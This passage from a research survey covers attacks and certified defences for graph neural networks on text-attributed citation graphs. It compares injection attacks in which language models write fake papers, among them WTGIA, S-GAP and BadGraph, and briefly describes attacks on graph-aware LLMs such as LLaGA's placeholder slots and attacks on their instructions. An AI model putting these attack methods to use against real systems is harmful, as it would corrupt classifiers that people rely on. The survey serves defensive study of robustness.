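| Citeseer, one by one | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Citeseer, standard relaxation | 97.0 | 92.0 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| Citeseer, second relaxation | 97.0 | 93.0 | 86.2 | 81.2 |

(Here pₑ is 0.7 and pₙ 0.9 for Cora-ML, and pₑ is 0.9 and pₙ 0.8 for Citeseer.)

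The one-by-one certificates all fail at once because p̃ is the same for every target. With few injected nodes, they do better than the collective certificate, because the relaxation loses some coverage. An owner can use both kinds of certificate with little extra computation, since both use the same votes. The second relaxation takes about a minute to solve for 140 injected nodes.

These tests have the same weakness as the earlier evasion results. Since pₙ is above one half in every row, the links can't decide the smoothed GCN's vote, so no injection attack could change any of the predictions. The collective method recovers part of a guarantee that follows more simply from the model's design. It would be more useful for a smoothed model whose predictions depend on links.

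### Sorting links instead of sampling copies

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a fixed set of subgraphs instead of random copies. In the version for injected nodes, each link becomes two one-way links, and a hash of each node's identifier assigns all of that node's outgoing links to one subgraph. An injected node can therefore send signals in only one subgraph and change at most one vote, however many links it has.

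If 250 of 300 subgraphs vote for one class and 50 for another, 99 fake nodes can at worst narrow the vote to 151 against 149, so the prediction stays the same. This guarantee has no statistical error and holds however many links the fake nodes have.

The hashed-subgraph method is also much faster. In Li and Wang's tests, certifying Pubmed took 43 seconds with this method and about 17 hours with node-aware bi-smoothing and 50,000 copies. An undefended GCN made its predictions in 0.02 seconds. The hashed-subgraph method also certified more nodes against injection than node-aware bi-smoothing did.

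On sparse graphs, though, it also relies mostly on the target's own words. With 30 subgraphs, a paper with six neighbours receives no signals in at least 24 of them, and the model casts the same vote in all of those. Links can decide the result only for papers with at least 15 neighbours. Links matter more on denser graphs, such as the Amazon product graph in the same tests, where nodes have about 70 neighbours on average.

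*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* extends the idea to poisoning by training a separate model on each subgraph. It assumes that the fake nodes have no training labels. The paper reports better results than node-aware bi-smoothing. However, in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the paper's guarantees against changed links vacuous because the certified accuracy is lower than an MLP's.

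They attribute the problem to sparsity. On Cora-ML, dividing the links among more than about 30 models made an ensemble of GCNs less accurate than an MLP. To fix this, they let each model predict extra links from its own share of the data and then train again. This restored the ensembles' clean accuracy to roughly 70% to 80% and produced certificates above the MLP's level. But the proof covers only changed links and labels, not added nodes.

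In the same paper, the MLP baseline reached 70.4% on Citeseer without any attack, higher than a GCN (67.5%) and a GAT (65.0%).

In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the accuracy lost to smoothing. Before the model classifies a thinned or noisy copy of the graph, their method uses the nodes' features to remove unlikely links and add likely ones. It also discards low-confidence votes. For a certificate against 20 added links on Citeseer, repairing the links raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9%. With both steps, certified accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.6%, and running time increased by less than 1%.

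This certificate covers changed links between existing nodes. Extending it to injection would take more work. The proofs for injected nodes assume that a disconnected fake paper has no influence, but a repair step that adds links between similar nodes could reconnect a fake paper that the thinning had cut off.

### Certificates for altered features

Ignoring links doesn't protect against changes to the target's own words, so a guarantee against those changes needs a different proof. For a linear model, the proof only requires adding up the effects of the most harmful changes. If the true class leads by 1.5 and the three most harmful word changes would reduce this lead by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, no set of three changes can flip the prediction, because together they can reduce the lead by at most 1.2.

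The ReLU in a GCN can make the effect of one change depend on the others. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) handles this with abstract interpretation, which bounds the model's outputs over a whole set of possible inputs instead of testing each input. If the true class scores highest everywhere within those bounds, the prediction is safe. On three node-classification datasets, the method gave tighter results than earlier certificates and ran faster.

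The guarantee from hashed subgraphs also covers some feature changes. In Li and Wang's version, rewriting the features of a node other than the target (an influencer attack) affects at most one vote, even if the attacker changes every word. But the target's own features appear in every subgraph, so the guarantee doesn't cover rewriting them (a direct attack), which could change all the votes.

Proofs against poisoned features are even more limited. According to Gosch and colleagues, one existing method works only for infinitely wide networks. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* gives a guarantee against them only for classifying whole graphs, because in node classification every node is part of every model's training data.

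## Attacks on graphs whose nodes carry text, since 2024

The certificates for injected nodes cover attackers who can choose any features. A real attacker has less freedom because, in a citation database for example, they can submit only papers, and the database's owner computes the features from the text. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of injection attacks that supply the text itself. It used text-attributed graphs, in which each node carries raw text such as a title and an abstract.

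Converting 0/1 word features back to text is fairly straightforward, because each 1 marks a word to use. Lei and colleagues used dictionaries of 500 words, and an average Cora paper contains about 30 of those words.

A language-model encoder turns a whole text into a dense vector, a list of numbers in which no single number stands for a word. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. GTR, the encoder used in most of the tests, always produces vectors of Euclidean length 1, so an attack that only keeps each number within the range of the data can choose vectors that GTR would never produce. Most vectors of length 1 probably don't match any readable text. The attacker also doesn't know which encoder the owner uses, and a dense vector would stand out if the owner's graph used word indicators.

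In the tests, the attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model, which the owner trained on clean data. The attacker adds 60 papers to Cora, 90 to Citeseer or 400 to Pubmed. This increases the number of papers by 2% to 3%, but the number of links by more than a fifth.

### Three ways to write a fake paper

ITGIA (inversion-based text-level graph injection attack) first computes harmful vectors and then tries to reverse the encoder to turn them into text. A separate model generates a text for each vector and revises it over 20 rounds. To keep the vectors close to ones that real text could produce, the attack rescales each to length 1 and adds HAO's reward for similarity. On Cora, the vectors of the finished texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 to the intended vectors, compared with 0.14 without HAO.

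VTGIA (the "vanilla" version) prompts GPT-3.5 to write papers that are unlike their future neighbours, that mix all the topics in the graph, or that belong to none of them. It then optimises the links, but it doesn't use gradients to write the text.

WTGIA (the word-frequency version) works with 0/1 features:

1. Start each fake paper with no words. Use a surrogate's gradients to add the most damaging dictionary words until the paper reaches its word limit.
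2. Have a language model write a title and an abstract that contain these words. With Llama 3 8B, which the attacker can run locally, also suppress the other dictionary words during writing.
3. Check which words are missing, ask for corrections, and keep the version that contains the most chosen words.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent under the most damaging of the link strategies tested:

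| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR features, no attack | 87.2 | 75.9 | 87.9 |
| Harmful vectors without text | 31.1 | 21.5 | 38.3 |
| ITGIA, with HAO | 65.7 | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| VTGIA | 80.8 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| Word features, no attack | 86.5 | 75.9 | 86.4 |
| Chosen words without text | 34.1 | 47.3 | 41.3 |
| WTGIA | 35.3 | 47.5 | 41.7 |

On Cora, harmful vectors lowered accuracy by 56 points, but the texts made from such vectors lowered it by only about 21. WTGIA lost almost none of its effect when its attack was turned into text, because a language model can follow a list of words much more exactly than an inversion model can reproduce a dense vector.

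### Readable text against damage

Lei and colleagues measured readability by perplexity, which is low when a language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text well. On Cora, average perplexity was 110 for genuine papers, 547 for ITGIA with HAO, 31 to 90 for WTGIA and 14 to 21 for VTGIA. The ITGIA texts were incoherent. The VTGIA texts read smoothly but were far more predictable than genuine papers, so a defender could look for unusually low perplexity, just as a search for overly typical nodes would expose GANI's fakes.

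Choosing a larger number of harmful words strengthens the attack only if the language model can fit them into the text. When no text had to be written, raising the limit on chosen words from an average paper's share of the dictionary to 20% lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 34.1% to 21.2%. When text was required, Llama 3 used 93% of the chosen words at the average limit (about 28 words), 87% at a limit of 10% of the dictionary (about 43) and 51% at 20% (about 51). On Cora and Citeseer, WTGIA did the most damage at a limit of about 10%. At higher limits, the language model seems to use the words that fit together easily, which are not necessarily the most harmful.

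A word limit also restricts attacks on homophily defenders. Suppose the target has k dictionary words, the fake paper may have m, and the defender cuts links with a cosine similarity below c. Lei and colleagues proved that the number of words the fake paper can take from outside the target's text is at most

m − c · √(m·k), rounded down.

If both papers have 30 words and c is 0.1, the fake paper needs only three of the target's words and can use 27 that the target doesn't contain. If c is 0.5, it can use 15 such words. But the formula covers only one target, and a fake paper in Cora could have up to 20 neighbours.

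A faster version of GNNGuard with c = 0.1 resisted the most damaging version of WTGIA well on two of the graphs. Its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.3% on Cora and from 74.7% to 70.2% on Citeseer. On Pubmed it fell from 86.5% to 62.1%, but only to 80.9% when the attack used the chosen words without writing abstracts. Writing the abstracts therefore made the attack stronger on Pubmed, perhaps because an abstract also contains common words that many genuine papers share.

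Layer normalisation, one of the best defences against earlier injections, helped less against real text. Under WTGIA, a GCN with layer normalisation reached 66.1% accuracy on Cora, but 52.3% on Citeseer and 50.1% on Pubmed. Lei and colleagues explain that earlier attacks often produced vectors of abnormal length, which the normalisation corrects, while vectors computed from real text have normal lengths.

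They also checked AFGSM's rule forbidding new word pairs, which is similar to Nettack's word co-occurrence test but simpler. At least 97% of the word pairs in their dictionaries already occurred together in some genuine paper, so the rule excluded almost nothing.

### When the owner changes the encoder

The owner can choose an encoder after the attacker has uploaded the papers. On Cora, WTGIA texts written by GPT-3.5 lowered the GCN's accuracy to as low as 36.0% with word features, but accuracy stayed between 76.0% and 83.7% with GTR. The link strategy that did the most damage with word features did the least with GTR, less than random links. ITGIA's texts, designed for GTR, had almost no effect on a model with word features because the dictionary contained few of their words.

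An owner can also do without a graph neural network and give a language model the target's text, with or without samples of its neighbours' texts. Lei and colleagues tested this against the strongest WTGIA texts, without giving the language model any labelled examples. The accuracies in per cent were:

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, with neighbours | 78.6 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
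| WTGIA, with neighbours | 74.8 | 67.7 | 89.3 |
| Without neighbours | 67.9 | 59.5 | 89.8 |

Injected papers can't affect the results in the last row, just as they can't affect the MLP baseline. On Pubmed, the language model gained nothing from the neighbours, so the owner could leave them out. On Cora and Citeseer, neighbours still helped under attack.

WTGIA optimised its words against a graph neural network, so this was not an adaptive test. The attack also used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, which are several generations old as of late 2026. Newer models could probably fit more of the chosen words into a readable abstract, but that alone would not make the words effective against another encoder.

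### GraphTextack: searching for links and features together

*GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025; AAAI 2026) attacks graph neural networks that get their features from language models. Its two victim models are a GCN with features from the encoder E5 and One-for-All, a model designed to work on many different graphs.

The attacker wants to lower accuracy on the whole graph and adds the fake nodes before the owner trains the model. The attacker has no surrogate or gradients, but can query the model for class probabilities. These assumptions are consistent only if an earlier version of the model can be queried.

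GraphTextack adds one fake node at a time, using an evolutionary search:

1. Create 30 candidates, each with a random set of links and a random class. The number of links follows the distribution in the genuine graph.
2. Give each candidate features sampled from the genuine nodes of its class.
3. Query the model and score each candidate.
4. Keep the best candidates and combine pairs of them, taking some links from each parent and the class from one. Change some of the results at random.
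5. Repeat for up to 50 generations, then add the best candidate to the graph.

The score is

```
α · average of |C'_v − C_v|  +  β · PageRank of the fake node

where v    runs over the nodes within two steps of the fake node
      C_v  = the probability of the model's top class for v before the injection
      C'_v = the same after the injection
      α, β = weights that the attacker sets
```

This score measures the size of changes in confidence, not errors. A fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 adds as much to the score as a rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and a prediction that flips from one class to another adds nothing if its confidence is 0.6 both before and after.

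GraphTextack searches over links and classes and takes its features from existing nodes, without writing any text. An attacker could reproduce those features by copying the text of a genuine paper, but a search for duplicates would find the copy.

The search also needs many queries. With 30 candidates in each of 50 generations, it scores up to 1,500 altered graphs per fake node. Increasing the number of nodes in Cora by 5% means adding 135 fake nodes and scoring up to about 200,000 altered graphs, although storing earlier answers avoids some queries.

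Ma, Trivedi and Koutra compared GraphTextack with 12 other attacks. The figures are One-for-All's accuracies in per cent, with 5% fake nodes for the injection attacks. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science.

| | Cora | Pubmed | WikiCS | ogbn-arxiv | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.0 | 71.7 | 76.3 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Strongest attack on text only | 74.4 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 75.5 |
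| PR-BCD, 5% of links changed | 74.8 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 77.9 |
| Strongest rival injection attack | 62.6 | 43.1 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 69.5 |
| GraphTextack | 62.0 | 42.1 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 69.1 |

GraphTextack and the other injection attacks did far more damage than the attacks that changed only text or only links. GraphTextack did the most damage on four of the five graphs, but never led by more than about a point. The budget may explain much of the gap between injection and PR-BCD, which changes only links, because 5% more nodes, each with the usual number of links, means about 10% more links. The Pubmed figures also need caution, because another table in the paper gives the accuracy without an attack as 76.2%.

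The ablations remove one part of the search at a time. With 5% fake nodes, removing the confidence term, the mixing of candidates or the random changes weakened the attack by 1.2 to 5.5 points on the three graphs tested. Removing PageRank weakened it by 0.4 to 2.0 points, and with some smaller shares of fake nodes the attack did slightly better without PageRank. No test combined chosen links with random classes or chosen classes with random links, so the experiments don't show how much the attack gains from searching for both together.

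The theoretical argument doesn't settle this either. It models the damage as

L_E · d_E + L_X · d_X + γ · d_E · d_X,

where d_E and d_X are the sizes of the changes to links and features, and the L's and γ are positive constants. Assuming that γ is positive already builds in the advantage of combining the two. The paper concludes that a combined attack does more damage for any fixed total budget, but this doesn't follow. If L_E is 3, L_X and γ are 1 and the total budget is 1, spending everything on links gives 3, while an even split gives only 2.25.

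These experiments also conflict with the finding that WTGIA transfers poorly between encoders. With 5% fake nodes, WTGIA lowered the accuracy of the GCN with E5 features on Cora from 80.0% to 55.1%. In these experiments the owner trained on the altered graph, and the standard split has far fewer labels than the 60% that Lei and colleagues used. Either difference could make the model more vulnerable, but no experiment isolates their effects.

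### Language models that plan an attack

*Navigating the Black Box* (2025) and later attacks use a language model for more than turning a list of words into an abstract. According to *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), *Navigating the Black Box* has a language model write candidate texts and uses explanations of a graph model's predictions to decide where to inject them.

In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to alter existing papers. Their attack, BadGraph, does not query the victim model. It first finds papers that differ strongly from the target. The language model then links the target to one of them, removes the link to the target's most relevant neighbour, and rewrites the target's title to suit the new neighbour's topic.

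BadGraph reduced performance by up to 76.3% in tests on both graph neural networks and language models. That figure may include some correct predictions counted as errors. If the attack gives a paper a title that describes a different topic, a classifier that assigns the paper to that topic may be right. Gosch and colleagues raised the same objection about large changes to links.

Li, Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers should plan text and links together. Their method, S-GAP, starts with a short plan for what the fake text should share with the target and what misleading content it should add. A language model turns the plan into several combinations of text and links, and a surrogate graph network measures how far each one lowers confidence in the original prediction. The language model then revises the plan. The procedure works for both injecting nodes and altering existing ones,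 without querying the victim model.

S-GAP was tested on four datasets against three systems that classify nodes with a language model. On average, its success rate was 7.02% higher than that of the strongest earlier attacks. Another language model rated the plausibility of the links on Cora. Earlier attacks produced many more implausible links than the genuine graph contains, while the ratings for S-GAP's links were close to those for genuine links. These ratings don't show whether an expert in the field would accept the links.

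In *Intruding with Words*, attacks did less damage when the injected text had to be readable. Li, Zheng and colleagues expect plausible text to make attacks on language models more effective, because such a model, unlike a GCN, can disregard a neighbour whose text is unrelated to the target. Both can be true if the value of plausible text to an attacker depends on the type of model under attack.

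Some weaknesses come from the way a system presents a graph to its language model. LLaGA arranges a node's neighbours in a fixed-length sequence and fills empty positions with placeholders. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack that puts malicious nodes in those positions. The attack was more effective on small graphs such as Cora and Citeseer.

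### Do language models make graph networks more robust?

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight ways of computing features with three graph neural networks and compared them with older features such as word indicators. They found the language-model features more robust, especially against changed links. When Meta-attack changed a number of links equal to 20% of the total, the relative drops in a GCN's accuracy were:

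| | Cora | Pubmed | Computer science papers since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older features | 7.9% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| LLaMA-2 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 9.4% |
| E5, fine-tuned | 4.5% | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| TAPE (GPT-3.5 explanations, then a smaller encoder) | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.2% |

The last column tests whether the models had simply seen the papers and their topics before. Most of the language models in the study were trained on data from before 2023, yet the advantage remained. A likely reason, given in the review *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025), is that a model with better features depends less on links. The review also notes that accuracy still falls considerably when an attacker changes a large share of the links.

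The results for altered text are less clear. Ma, Wang and Yan concluded that language-model features were more robust here too, and that text attacks did much less damage than attacks on links. But on Pubmed, under the strongest text attack, a GCN's accuracy fell by 0.8% with older features and by 4.7% with E5. Six of the eight language-model methods had a larger relative drop than the older features, although their accuracy remained higher. The attacks changed only the texts in the training set, which made up 10% of the nodes. They used general methods for misleading language models and ignored links.

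Combining the attacks made the difference between feature types clearer. On Pubmed, a GCN with E5 features had 84.7% accuracy under Meta-attack alone and 77.1% with the text attack added. With older features, adding the text attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary graph neural networks, robust versions and graph language models on ten datasets, and reached a different overall conclusion. According to a summary of the paper, models can resist attacks on text or attacks on links, but rarely both. The E5 results on Pubmed fit this pattern, since E5's features helped against changed links but made the model more sensitive to changed text.

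Both comparisons use some old language models, so their results may not hold for the models of late 2026. Ma, Wang and Yan used GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, while the code page for the study by Lei, Yi and colleagues lists GPT-4o-mini for writing attacks and Mistral-7B among the models attacked. A newer benchmark would also need to cover attacks on the instructions given to the language model. *TrustGLM* (2025) includes these alongside attacks on text and links.

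### Finding malicious links with a language model

Language models can also clean the graph before a graph neural network uses it. *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2024) presents LLM4RGNN, which works like GCN-Jaccard but compares the meaning of the texts instead of counting shared words. A fine-tuned local language model rates the links, and the defence removes those with low ratings, then adds links that seem to be missing.

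Its tests included Meta-attack with 1,053 malicious links in Cora and 845 in Citeseer. Much of the improvement came from removing suspicious links, and adding links improved accuracy further. Raising the cut-off removes more malicious links but also more useful ones. Fine-tuning needed only 5,000 examples and cost about $47.

Ma, Wang and Yan also proposed a defence that cleans the graph using language-model features. Accuracy was sometimes higher on the cleaned graph than on the original, so the defence may also have removed genuine links that were misleading.

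Meta-attack doesn't use the papers' text, so many of its links probably join largely unrelated papers. S-GAP produces links that a language model rates about as plausible as genuine ones. A detector that relies on similar judgements, as LLM4RGNN does, could miss these links, so its results against Meta-attack are weak evidence of how well it would work against S-GAP.
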